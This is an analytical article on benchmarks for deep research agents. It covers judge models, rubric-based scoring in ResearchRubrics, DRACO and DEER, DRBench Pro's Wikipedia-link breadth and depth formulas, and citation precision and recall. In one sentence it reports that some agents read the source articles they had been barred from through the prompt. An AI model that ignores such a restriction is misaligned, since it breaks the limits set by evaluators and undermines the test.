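The organisers replaced the judge because Google had announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026. In May they tested three possible replacements on the 200 human-scored reports, according to Du and colleagues' code repository for *DeepResearch Bench* (2026). GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73.00% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71.33% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 71.00%. GPT-5.5 became the official judge, and since June the organisers have accepted only its scores. They kept the old and new scores on separate leaderboards because the two judges' scores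 are not comparable.

GPT-5.5 has the highest pairwise agreement of any judge the organisers have tested, but its correlation with the experts' averages for the four agents is 89.70, well below the plain prompt's 98.89. With so few agents, a change in one average can cause a drop this large. Pairwise agreement, which uses 300 comparisons, is the better guide for choosing a judge.

On 14 September 2026, ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch led the leaderboard with 55.99, followed by cellcog-max with 55.78 and SPIA DeepResearch with 55.12. Meituan also ran newer commercial agents through the same evaluation, though these are not official entries. Meituan's own LongCat-DeepResearch scored 55.25, ChatGPT's agent 54.95, Claude's 53.43 and Gemini's 50.21.

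A score of 55.99 means the judge marked the top agent's reports about 27% higher than the references. If the references had averaged 8.0 out of 10, the agent would have needed more than 10, so GPT-5.5 must usually mark them lower than 8.0. If the references averaged 7.0, the top agent would average about 8.9, and a perfect one would score 58.8. The top agent could then gain less than three more points, and developers will find it increasingly hard to show progress unless the organisers choose stronger references.

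The overall score also includes too many other qualities to be a good measure of completeness. LongCat led ChatGPT's agent by only 0.30 points overall, a difference that Meituan doesn't claim is statistically significant. It led by 0.80 on comprehensiveness (56.21 against 55.41) but trailed on readability (49.96 against 51.51). Meituan acknowledges that its system favours coverage and that its reports can be long, dense and repetitive.

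## ResearchRubrics and DRACO: criteria written by experts

Some evaluators have people write the criteria beforehand, whereas RACE has the judge write its own. They keep each criterion narrow enough that the judge only has to decide whether the report meets it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces this method to educational measurement.

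ResearchRubrics, which Sharma and colleagues built mostly at the data company Scale AI, has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per prompt. It took over 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 per prompt. That is nearly twice as much as LiveResearchBench took.

### How the criteria came about

The team took ideas for prompts from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming. The topics include machine learning, history, business planning and consumer research such as finding an apartment within a budget. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them and sent them back until they were good enough, and a third made the final changes. Language models played no part in the writing because Sharma and colleagues wanted to avoid anchoring, which may also have inflated the agreement between people and machines at TREC.

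Reviewers could change both the prompt and its criteria a great deal. In the team's example, the first draft of the prompt is a casual question about whether social media is good or bad for us, and one criterion is that the answer talks about "different stuff like politics", with a weight of 1. The final prompt is a request for an analysis of each main area of society, and the matching criterion requires at least five areas and has a weight of 5.

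Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing and evaluating tasks. These experts wrote criteria in fields they knew but did not necessarily specialise in, so someone who has never practised medicine could have written the criteria for a medical question.

The criteria fall into six groups. Explicit criteria cover what the prompt asks for, and implicit ones cover what a well-informed reader would expect anyway. If the city council asked only whether to introduce a congestion charge, the burden on low-income drivers would be an implicit criterion. The other groups are synthesis, use of references, communication and following instructions, so the overall score measures more than completeness.

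Even explicit criteria involve some interpretation. The documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, includes a prompt that asks for a plan for all of Independence Day in Washington, DC. One criterion, with the top weight of 5, requires the plan to start by 9 a.m. and run until at least 10 p.m., so a sensible itinerary that started at 10 a.m. would fail it.

### From weights to a score

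Each criterion has a weight between −5 and +5. Negative criteria describe faults, such as factual errors, irrelevant material or wordiness. Criteria with a weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, are called mandatory, and the rest are optional. The judge decides whether the report meets each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and the score is:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) for all criteria / sum of the positive weights

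Faults lower the numerator but don't count in the denominator, so a report that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 100%.

The final social media prompt asks whether social media has done society more good or more harm overall, with evidence for both sides in each area. Sharma and colleagues print three of its criteria, paraphrased below. Suppose a report covers six areas, mentions calls for regulation without naming any law, and makes a few claims about teenage anxiety without citing a source.

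| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Three-level points | Yes/no points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least five areas of society | +5 | met | +5 | +5 |
| Describes a law or policy response in at least one area | +3 | partly met | +1.5 | 0 |
| Makes sweeping claims, especially about mental health, without citations | −4 | partly met | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4.5 | 5 |

The positive weights add up to 8, so the report scores 4.5/8, or 56%, under three-level grading. Yes/no grading treats "partly met" as "not met", which gives 5/8, or 63%. The report loses its half credit for regulation but also avoids the penalty for uncited claims. Yes/no grading usually lowers scores because most criteria are positive, but it raises them when faults are only partly present. If the judge had ruled the fault fully present, the yes/no score would drop to 1/8, or 13%. A single verdict affects the score much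 less in a full rubric of about 26 criteria.

A report can also score well without meeting every mandatory criterion. Sharma and colleagues describe a response that lacks a mandatory element as fundamentally flawed, but the formula only gives the element a large weight. If the positive weights add up to 75, a report that misses one criterion of weight 5 and meets all the others still scores 93%. Evaluators who want to treat mandatory criteria as requirements should separately report how many each agent failed.

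### Where the agents lost points

In the original test, none of the three agents reached 68%.

| Agent (2025) | Three levels | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to missed implicit context and inadequate reasoning about the information the agents found. Implicit criteria made up 45% to 49% of an agent's failures on an average prompt that contained any. But implicit criteria are one of the two largest groups, so they would account for many failures even if they were no harder to meet than the rest.

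Scores for each group are better evidence, and Meituan published them for four newer agents in September 2026. All four scored 7 to 16 points lower on implicit criteria than on explicit ones, and their synthesis scores were about as low as their implicit ones. This supports the original finding, although the agents had other weaknesses. Gemini's agent scored 33% on citation quality, and no agent scored above 65% on communication.

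The evidence that agents do worse on prompts needing many dependent reasoning steps is thinner than Sharma and colleagues' phrase "sharp drops" suggests. The three agents' average scores fell by only 3 to 6 points between the prompts with the fewest steps and those with the most, and the group with the fewest steps had just 19 prompts.

Length may explain part of the gap in scores between agents. Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words, OpenAI's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800, and their scores ranked in the same order. Among reports by the same agent, the correlation between length and score was only 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI, and weaker for Perplexity, so length accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in each agent's scores. Sharma and colleagues suggest that longer reports score higher mostly because they contain more of the required content, but acknowledge that only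 an experiment that varied length and held content constant could settle the question.

Scores have risen since then. These September 2026 figures from Meituan use yes/no grading, so they are comparable to the 61.5% above, not the 67.7%.

| Agent (2026) | Score |
|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 79.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 74.2% |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 72.9% |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 64.9% |

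OpenAI's agent has gained more than 14 points in under a year, so it was evidently not close to any fundamental limit in how it was built. Sharma and colleagues had blamed the systems' failures on such limits.

The comparison between agents is rough. LongCat's score covers all 101 prompts, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's cover only those for which both had graded reports, and Claude's comes from an outside source that Meituan couldn't check prompt by prompt. Meituan also compared versions of LongCat's planning and editing stages on some of the ResearchRubrics prompts during development, so part of LongCat's lead of almost six points could come from tuning to this benchmark.

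### Yes/no verdicts and the wording of criteria

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the grading by comparing the verdicts of three LLM judges with those of nine people, who graded all 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three-level verdicts. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the agents any better.

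The second half of that conclusion looks right, at least for these three agents, since both methods rank them in the same order and the yes/no scores are slightly further apart. The difference in agreement is less informative. If all verdicts were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would get a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. That 17-point gap is close to the observed gaps of 16 to 22 points, so most of the improvement may come from having fewer verdicts to choose from. Yes/no verdicts are still a reasonable default because they are simpler, but these figures don't show that judges apply the criteria better with them.

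Judges and people disagreed on a somewhat larger share of the criteria for references and synthesis than of the criteria in other groups. They disagreed less on mandatory criteria, which helps because those have the most weight.

Many criteria include a few examples in brackets. The one on regulation, for instance, names Section 230 and COPPA, two US internet laws. Removing such examples lowered agreement on yes/no verdicts by 1 to 3 points. Under the judge's instructions, the examples are not exhaustive, so a report can get credit for a different law.

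In a second experiment, a language model rewrote every criterion to make it more detailed. Sharma and colleagues report that agreement fell by 15 to 20%. In their results table, yes/no agreement drops from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, which is not much better than guessing. They take this as proof that automated expansion cannot replace expert curation.

I think that goes too far, because the experiment tested an unusual kind of rewriting. The model had to turn each criterion into one sentence of about 100 words, adding facts, definitions and any information it thought was missing. A criterion that originally required one law might then require a law, its date and its effects. The people probably graded the reports against the original wording, so a judge could apply the new version perfectly and still disagree with them. We can safely conclude that padding a good criterion changes what it requires.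 A model that drafts short criteria from scratch might do much better.

### DRACO: more criteria and heavier penalties

Perplexity, whose agent came last of the three on ResearchRubrics, published its own benchmark, *DRACO*, in February 2026. It has 100 tasks in ten domains, including finance, law, medicine and shopping, with an average of 39.3 criteria per task. Perplexity's own system ranks first on it.

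DRACO's tasks began as real requests to Perplexity's agent, sampled from those where users had disliked the answer. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific and usually broader, for example by adding a professional role or more companies to compare. The 26 people who developed the rubrics included doctors, lawyers, financial analysts and engineers, so they were closer to specialists than the ResearchRubrics writers. But they spent 45 to 60 minutes per task drafting the criteria with a language model's help, which again raises the risk of anchoring on the model's suggestions. A second expert then reviewed each draft.

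About half of DRACO's criteria check whether the report correctly states a particular fact, much as nuggets do. The rest cover breadth and depth of analysis, presentation and citations. The judge gives only yes/no verdicts, and the scoring formula is the same as for ResearchRubrics except that scores can't go below 0 or above 100%.

DRACO's penalties are far heavier, though. Positive weights go up to 20, while dangerous medical advice can lose a report 500 points, usually enough to cancel everything else it has earned. No single ResearchRubrics criterion can do that. But one mistaken verdict by the judge can reduce a good report's score to zero, so Perplexity also publishes the unweighted share of criteria passed, which gives similar overall results.

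| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (with Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research (with Claude Opus 4.5) | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 59.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 46.7% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9% |

Perplexity has an interest in the result, but two features of the design work against its agent. The tasks come from requests that had gone badly for it, and the experts had to revise a task or its rubric whenever the agent scored above 90%. They did this for about 45% of the tasks, and no competitor faced the same test.

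The choice of competitors favoured Perplexity. Its agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was new that month, while OpenAI's two agents dated from June 2025. Claude took part as an ordinary model with tools because Anthropic didn't offer its research mode to developers. The fairest comparison is between Perplexity's agent and Claude Opus 4.6 on its own, since both use the same model, and the agent leads by 10.7 points. The top four systems keep their order under two other judges, although the leader's score ranges from 50.4% to 75.5%. An evaluation by a group that doesn't sell a research agent would be more convincing.

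If the experts keep revising under the 90% rule until the agent loses points, its scores depend partly on when they stop. So we can't conclude from scores of 70.5% on DRACO and 48.7% on ResearchRubrics that Perplexity's agent improved by 22 points.

### Is the rubric itself complete?

A coverage score of 100% means only that the report contains everything the rubric writers thought of. A second reviewer may catch some omissions but can easily miss the same things as the first. Two teams could test for this directly by independently writing rubrics for the same query and counting the criteria they have in common.

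Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, did something similar in November, with a language model as the second team. They used tasks that already had criteria written by practitioners in legal due diligence, the review of documents before a deal. In one task, the system receives eight documents about a software supplier and must write a memo for a procurement committee. The practitioners' rubric has 73 criteria, one of which requires the summary to give the contract's total value of $43.2 million.

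The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the task and the documents but not the rubric. It searched for possible criteria in several ways: freely, one contract clause at a time, by following a company or person from document to document, and by checking whether the memo should reflect each stated fact. It also revised its candidates to add missing figures and dates. This produced 336 to 478 candidates per task, which together covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. Searching in a new way added 6 to 10 points of coverage, while generating more candidates in the same way added at most 1.5.

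Marking a memo against 400 criteria is impractical, so the researchers ranked the candidates and kept the top 60, about as many as the experts had written. These recovered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria. When the researchers instead used the experts' list to pick the candidates, 60 were enough to recover 87.6%, as much as the full set did. The model had generated most of the experts' criteria, but the ranking left many of them out of the top 60. The researchers call this difference of 52.7 points the coverage-selection gap.

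Much of that gap may come from a poor ranking method. It scores each candidate by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours, on the theory that an idea the model keeps producing is probably important. The top 60 can then fill up with versions of the same few requirements, while an essential point that appears only once ranks near the bottom. Karkehabadi and colleagues also tried two ways of having a language model prune the pool, but both removed too many useful criteria. When the same model was simply asked once for a rubric, the result covered about 78% of the experts' criteria, so a model can do better than 34.9% on its own.

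The study had only four test tasks, all of the same kind. GPT-5.6 Sol also matched candidates to the experts' criteria, and no person checked the results. The exact percentages could change considerably with more tasks or a different matcher. But the gap appeared on all four tasks, and it is so large that a moderately lenient or strict matcher probably wouldn't remove it.

The 87.6% figure is calculated as if the experts' lists were complete, but these results don't show whether they were. Many of the hundreds of unmatched candidates are probably trivial or repetitive, but some may be requirements that the lawyers forgot. Experts building a rubric could write their own list first, then have a model suggest candidates and decide which to add. That would limit anchoring and still make use of what the model does well.

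### One rubric for every report

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 101 items to reports on 50 expert-level tasks in 13 fields, rather than using a new rubric for each query. It condenses 80 existing standards for research and professional writing into seven dimensions. The 101 items cover five of these, including analytical soundness and structure, and an LLM judge scores each item from 1 to 10. A separate check of claims against sources covers the other two dimensions.

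Han and colleagues argue that criteria which change with the task make it hard to compare scores or diagnose an agent's weaknesses. On ResearchRubrics, a score of 70% on one prompt and 60% on another may mean that the second report was worse, or only that its rubric was stricter. Under a fixed rubric, a low score on an item always refers to the same requirement. This allowed them to report that deep research agents often fail to state the scope and assumptions of their reports, a weakness that would be hard to spot if only some rubrics mentioned it.

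But a fixed rubric item can't cover the facts that matter for a particular query. The judge can check whether a report on the congestion charge defines its scope, but the rubric has no item about low-income drivers. Han and colleagues therefore had specialists write guidance for each task, listing what an adequate report should contain. DEER combines this guidance with the fixed items, and the team tested what each part contributes. Two specialists rated each of 45 reports, and five LLM judges scored the same reports with increasing amounts of help.

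| What the judge received | Pairwise agreement with experts | Agreement among the five judges (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| A request for one overall score | 68% | 0.46 |
| The dimensions | 77% | 0.32 |
| The dimensions and the fixed items | 76% | 0.33 |
| All of these and the task's guidance | 84% | 0.55 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. With the detailed fixed items, the judges agreed with the experts no better than with the broad dimensions, and they agreed with one another less than when they gave a single overall score. Both kinds of agreement improved clearly once the judges had the guidance for the task. With 45 reports the results are uncertain, but they suggest that judges mainly need guidance on what a good answer to the particular question contains.

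An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent's reports are complete should write criteria for each query. The percentages will depend on how strict the criteria writers are, but the ranking of agents is still meaningful because they all face the same rubric on each query. Fixed items are more useful to a developer who wants to know which general skills to improve, but they still require expert work. For each of its 50 tasks, DEER needed one specialist to write the guidance and another to review it.

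## DRBench Pro: criteria derived from existing texts

Writing criteria by hand is slow, but many topics already have published texts that cover what matters. An evaluator can turn the contents of a survey article, an expert report or a set of encyclopedia pages into criteria and use those as the denominator of the coverage score. Language models do most of the conversion, so these benchmarks can be much larger than ResearchRubrics or DRACO.

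### Criteria from surveys and expert articles

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn sections of academic survey articles into 21,400 queries in 75 fields, with about 160,000 criteria. The model dropped queries to which experts might give very different answers, so the most open questions are missing. Thirty-one people with PhD-level training then judged how leaving out a criterion would affect an answer. They said the answer would get worse for 69% to 74% of the criteria, depending on how the model had produced them. The rest were faulty or dispensable.

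*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) started from 132 openly licensed articles by experts. A model drafted a task and criteria from each article, and had to start again if the article itself met less than 90% of the criteria on facts or on analysis. Specialists then spent more than 400 hours revising the drafts, partly to remove criteria that were true to the article but not essential to the task. The final set has 9,430 criteria, or about 71 per task.

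Each criterion includes the expected content. For example, it might require a report to say that small cities lose workers because the available jobs don't suit the workers, rather than just to give reasons for the loss. The judge therefore needs no knowledge of the subject. On ten reports that people had also marked, it agreed with them on 92% of verdicts. But a report that makes a good case for a different explanation fails the criterion.

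OpenAI's agent did best in the original test, meeting 45.4% of the criteria. Scores have since risen to 51.35% for Meituan's agent, 56.1% at the top of Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, and 61.95% for DuMate-DeepResearch, according to an abstract reposted by Wizwand. These figures are only roughly comparable, since Meituan used a different judge from the original and Mercor uses 130 of the tasks. Agents are not allowed to consult the source article, but Li and colleagues could enforce this only through the prompt, and some agents read it anyway. The team gave no credit for criteria that a report met by citing that article.

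Criteria derived from a single article can miss questions that similar articles address. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured this problem on 3,079 Chinese financial reports, sorted into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers. It listed the questions that recur within each type and found that a typical report addressed only 54% of them. It then rescored ten agents using only the questions addressed by the one report behind each task. Average scores rose by 10.5 points, and the new ranking had a tau of only 0.60 with the original, compared with 0.81 for random sets of questions of the same size. The choice of source text can therefore change which agent looks better. Some of the gaps are reasonable, because a question that matters for one company may not matter for another. Ten reports together covered 96% of the questions, so evaluators can avoid most of the problem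 by combining several texts.

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have an agent search the web for material before it writes the criteria, instead of giving it a fixed source. They tested the criteria only as a training signal, so we don't know whether this method produces more complete criteria than a fixed source does.

### From Wikipedia links to criteria

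*DRBench Pro*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Zhejiang University and Tencent, draws on hundreds of linked Wikipedia pages for each query. The researchers chose two starting pages in each of 24 subject areas, including pages on the Treaty of Waitangi, the Cunard Line and roguelikes, a genre of dungeon-exploration video games.

Claude Opus 4.8 built a tree of about 1,500 links from each starting page. It selected 50 linked pages, then up to five links from each of those, then up to five more from each page selected in that second step. A branch is one of the 50 pages and everything below it. From each tree, Claude picked three groups of ten branches so that each group would make a coherent research topic. This gave 144 cases.

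Claude then wrote a query for each case. It was given all the pages in the ten branches but had to avoid naming them or turning them into a checklist. The roguelike query asks how the genre formed around 1980, and mentions earlier games, hardware limits, tabletop role-playing, key people and how games reached players.

Finally, Claude wrote one criterion for each link, using only the summaries of the two pages and the text around the link. One criterion requires the report to mention that *Rogue* became popular partly through its inclusion in a version of the Unix operating system. There are 44,102 criteria in all, or about 306 per case, and 80% of them are three links away from the starting page. The whole construction cost $1,611 in model calls, or about $11 per case.

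### Breadth and depth

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether the report fully covers each link, and partial coverage counts as none. DRBench Pro calculates breadth and depth separately, working from the ends of the tree back to the start, because the share of links covered would not show whether a report touches on many branches or follows a few of them a long way.

Let x be 1 if the report covers a link and 0 if it doesn't. For a link with nothing below it, breadth and depth both equal x. For any other link:

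breadth = 0.6x + 0.4 × (average breadth of the links below)

depth = 0.25x + 0.75 × d × (0.75 + 0.25x)

Here d is a weighted average of the depths of the links below. The highest depth gets a weight of 1, the next ½, the next ¼, and so on, so a report can do well on depth by following one line of enquiry. The final bracket equals 1 if the report covers the link and 0.75 if it doesn't, so a gap in a chain reduces the credit for everything beyond it by a quarter.

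The breadth of the whole report is the plain average over its branches, and its depth is the same kind of weighted average as d. The overall score is their geometric mean:

overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

The geometric mean of two unequal scores is lower than their ordinary average, so great depth can't fully make up for a report's poor breadth.

Suppose a small tree about congestion charging has three branches, each a chain of three links.

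| Branch | First link | Second link | Third link |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | London's charge | the authority that runs it | the authority's travel card |
| Economics | William Vickrey, an economist who advocated charging | the type of auction named after him | online auctions |
| Health | exhaust fumes | fine particles | asthma |

Reports C and D each meet three of the nine criteria. Report C covers only the first link of each chain, while Report D covers the whole health chain and none of the others.

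| | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 33% | 33% |
| Breadth | 60% | 33% |
| Depth | 25% | 57% |
| Overall coverage | 39% | 44% |

In report C, every branch has a breadth of 0.6 and a depth of 0.25, so the report's averages are also 0.6 and 0.25. In report D, the health branch scores 1 on both measures and the others score 0. The report's breadth is therefore 1/3, and its depth is 1 / (1 + ½ + ¼), or 0.57. A report that covered only the three last links would also meet three criteria, but would score 22.5% overall because it skips the links that lead to them.

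The formulas also give some criteria far more weight than others. In a full case with ten branches and 310 links, each first link is worth 6 points of breadth, while the 250 third links are worth 16 points in total. A report that covered every first and second link but no third links would meet 19% of the criteria but score 61% overall.

### Results

The developers collected reports from 16 agents in July and August 2026. Seven of the agents shared a set-up that could search only a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The other nine searched the web.

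| Agent | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.04% | 53.09% | 61.91% | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | 50.98% | 49.06% | 53.69% | 1,732 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 49.45% | 45.77% | 54.32% | 5,298 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Wikipedia only | 47.94% | 46.62% | 50.37% | 2,302 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.80% | 43.13% | 53.96% | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 46.06% | 40.00% | 54.08% | 8,987 |
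| Qwen3.8 Max, web search | 36.53% | 31.08% | 44.09% | 3,091 |

Claude Opus 5 came first on both measures and led in 23 of the 24 subject areas. A report could score higher than the model's 57.04% while covering fewer than a fifth of the links, so the score is not the percentage of links covered.

Measuring breadth and depth separately shows differences that a single score would hide. On a query about the British entertainment mogul Lew Grade, Grok and Perplexity scored 40% and 39% overall, but Grok had a breadth of 54% and a depth of 30%, while Perplexity had a breadth of 27% and a depth of 55%.

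Grok beat Perplexity with reports a fifth as long, so length helps less than we might expect. But length still affects a given model's score. When the developers asked Qwen3.8 Max for 1,200 words on 24 of the queries, its reports shrank by nearly half and its score fell from 49% to 43%.

An earlier Claude model built the benchmark and may have chosen topics that favour Claude. To check this, the developers had another company's model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten cases from the same starting pages. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest average score of the four models compared, but its lead over Grok fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, and their average ranks were nearly tied at 1.8 and 1.9. Ten cases are too few to tell how much of Claude's original lead came from the choice of builder.

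### Agreement with people

To test the judge, annotators with PhD-level training labelled 3,695 criteria across 12 reports. Gemini's agreement with them, again measured by macro-F1, was 0.893. Accuracy would be misleading if the reports did not cover most links. If a report covered 20 of 100 links, a judge that always answered "not covered" would be 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44 because its F1 for the covered links would be 0.

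The judges on ResearchRubrics reached 0.72 to 0.76, so Gemini did well here. It probably had an easier task, because checking whether a report states a particular relationship is narrower than judging whether its synthesis is adequate. Good agreement on whether the relationship is stated also doesn't show that it belongs in the report.

In a second test, which bears more directly on quality, three annotators rated each of 72 reports, by six agents on 12 queries, for breadth, depth and overall quality. Within each query, the benchmark's overall scores had an average tau of 0.751 with the overall ratings, so the two agreed on the order of roughly 88% of pairs. A simple count of covered links had a tau of 0.508, or agreement on about 75% of pairs. The tree structure therefore seems to make the scores match the annotators' ratings considerably better.

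This result is more impressive because the six agents have nearly equal averages on the full benchmark, between 44.8% and 47.8%. The agreement can't come mainly from telling strong agents from weak ones, as much of it did at TREC. But 12 queries is a small sample. The developers also don't report how well the three annotators agreed with one another or how well length alone would have predicted the ratings, although the agents' average report lengths ranged from about 1,500 to 9,000 words.

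### Criteria that the query never asked for

A report can lose credit for omitting something that the query gave no reason to include. One criterion for the roguelike query requires the report to say that games used predefined "seed" values to generate very large worlds. OpenAI's agent explained how early games created random dungeons and why this suited computers with little memory, but it failed the criterion because it didn't mention seeds. The developers describe this point as an "optional technical extension", but it counts towards the score like any other third link.

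They could argue that a good researcher has to work out what belongs in a report. That is a fair argument for implicit criteria, such as the burden on low-income drivers, but someone has to decide that the query implies them, as the human writers of ResearchRubrics did. In DRBench Pro, a link gets a criterion because it is in the tree, and the query is written to conceal that link.

The developers reviewed all 144 queries and found them worth researching and answerable from public sources. They also checked 24 queries for leaks and found only 8 of 7,385 hidden page titles in the text. Neither check tests whether a good answer would need the hidden material, and better concealment makes an agent guess more. Unlike Yifei and colleagues, the developers report no test in which people judged the relevance of individual criteria.

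Their experiment on what agents leave out makes the problem clearer. For the seven models limited to Wikipedia, they applied the same criteria to the pages each model retrieved and then to its report. The reports failed to fully cover 47% of the criteria that the retrieved pages had fully covered. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of the first links but only 46% of the third. Some of these omissions were surely failures, but others may have been sensible decisions to leave out a distant detail. The developers acknowledge that models may prefer different content, but the score penalises both kinds of omission equally.

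A single third link has very little effect on a score, so one odd criterion does no harm. But hundreds of them together could favour agents that include more side topics. The agreement with the annotators' ratings suggests that any such bias doesn't badly distort the order of reports, at least among those six agents. To settle this, specialists could mark each criterion as essential, optional or irrelevant for a sample of queries, and the developers could then rescore the agents on the essential ones alone.

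### Wikipedia as a guide to relevance

A Wikipedia link shows that an editor saw some connection between two topics, which is a much weaker standard than being needed to answer a question. Claude's selection improves on this at the first step, where it is told to choose pages that would support research on the starting topic. At later steps, it is told to choose pages central to the previous page, so the chain can drift away from the subject even if each step is reasonable, as in the made-up example that went from congestion charging to online auctions.

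The selection also depends on which model makes it. When Kimi rebuilt the ten cases, with new trees, queries and criteria, all four agents' average scores fell by 12 to 18 points. Kimi may have chosen more obscure links or written stricter criteria. Either way, an agent's score measures how much it covers of one model's selection from Wikipedia, and an equally defensible selection could give a very different score.

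Agents may also score higher by reading Wikipedia, the source of the criteria. Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points higher when it could search only Wikipedia than when it searched the web, although its reports were shorter. The developers attribute the difference to the research workflow, but the workflow and the search source both changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The developers could separate them by changing only the search source. Li and colleagues bar agents from their source articles to prevent this advantage, but barring agents from all of Wikipedia would make the task much less realistic.

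The developers have no evidence that Wikipedia's links match what a specialist would include. They compare their rankings with those of ten earlier benchmarks and find several similar orderings, such as OpenAI's agent ahead of Perplexity's. This is only mild support, because the model versions differ and some orderings conflict.

### What a score of 100% would mean

To score 100%, a report would have to state every relationship in its part of the tree. At the average length of Claude's reports, that means stating a new one about every 17 words, and four fifths of them would be three steps away from the topic. Few readers would want such a report. Part of the 43 points that Claude missed may therefore be material that a good report should omit, although the developers say that its score of 57.04% leaves "substantial room for improvement".

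A perfect score is easier to interpret on DeepResearch Bench II, because the source article itself had to meet at least 90% of the drafted criteria on facts and analysis. It means roughly that a report contains what one group of experts chose to publish. DRBench Pro has no comparable human standard. If specialists wrote reports on a few dozen of its queries, their scores would show how much of the gap the agents ought to close.

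## Citation precision, citation recall and the FACT score

Coverage scores don't measure whether the pages a report cites support its claims, so evaluators score citations separately. They mostly use variants of citation precision and citation recall, two measures that predate deep research agents.

### Two measures from 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four products that answered questions in prose with numbered links. They wanted every statement about the world to have a source that backs it, and every citation to back its statement. This gives two measures:

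- citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements that need a source
- citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

A system that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If it instead made only one citation in a long answer, and that citation was correct, its precision would be perfect but its recall would be very low.

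Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement. They required a source for nearly every sentence, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. The main exceptions were the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

Human raters then read the cited pages. For recall, they decided whether a sentence would still be acceptable if it began "according to these pages". For precision, they rated each citation as giving full, partial or no support. Partial support counted only if the sentence's citations together supported all of it and no single citation did. For example, if a sentence says that a congestion charge cut traffic and raised bus use, and it cites one page that supports the traffic claim and another that supports the bus claim, both citations count.

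The 34 raters spent about four minutes on each answer that had citations. On a sample of 250 answers that three people rated, any two raters agreed on more than 82% of judgements.

| System (early 2023) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
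| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The widely known average recall of 51.5% includes YouChat, which scored far lower than the other three systems. Without it, the average is 65%. These figures describe products from early 2023 and can't be used to judge today's agents, but the definitions are still in use.

Recall also varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% on Google searches that had a short factual answer but only 44.3% on essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Liu and colleagues suggest that when no retrieved page answers a question directly, the system adds statements of its own. The essay questions are probably the closest in the study to what people ask a deep research agent.

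The systems that raters found most useful had the least precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and precision. Liu and colleagues think copying from sources explains this. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations precise but its answers less relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution.

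The explanation is plausible, but the correlation comes from only four system averages, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. One more product could have changed the correlation considerably. A safer conclusion is that an answer can seem useful without good citations. Raters judged usefulness before they checked any sources, and they gave the highest rating to YouChat, whose citations fully supported only one statement in nine.

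### How FACT works

As Du and colleagues describe it, FACT, the citation half of DeepResearch Bench, has four steps:

1. A language model extracts each statement that has a citation and pairs it with the address of the cited page.
2. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one of the pairs.
3. A web service, Jina Reader, fetches the text of each page.
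4. The model decides whether the text is sufficient evidence for the statement, yes or no.

FACT then computes two numbers:

- citation accuracy of a report = supported pairs / all pairs judged
- effective citations = supported pairs in all reports / number of tasks

Citation accuracy is DeepResearch Bench's version of citation precision. The benchmark averages it over reports, so a report with five citations counts as much as one with 150. A report with no pairs scores zero, so an agent can't avoid the test by citing nothing.

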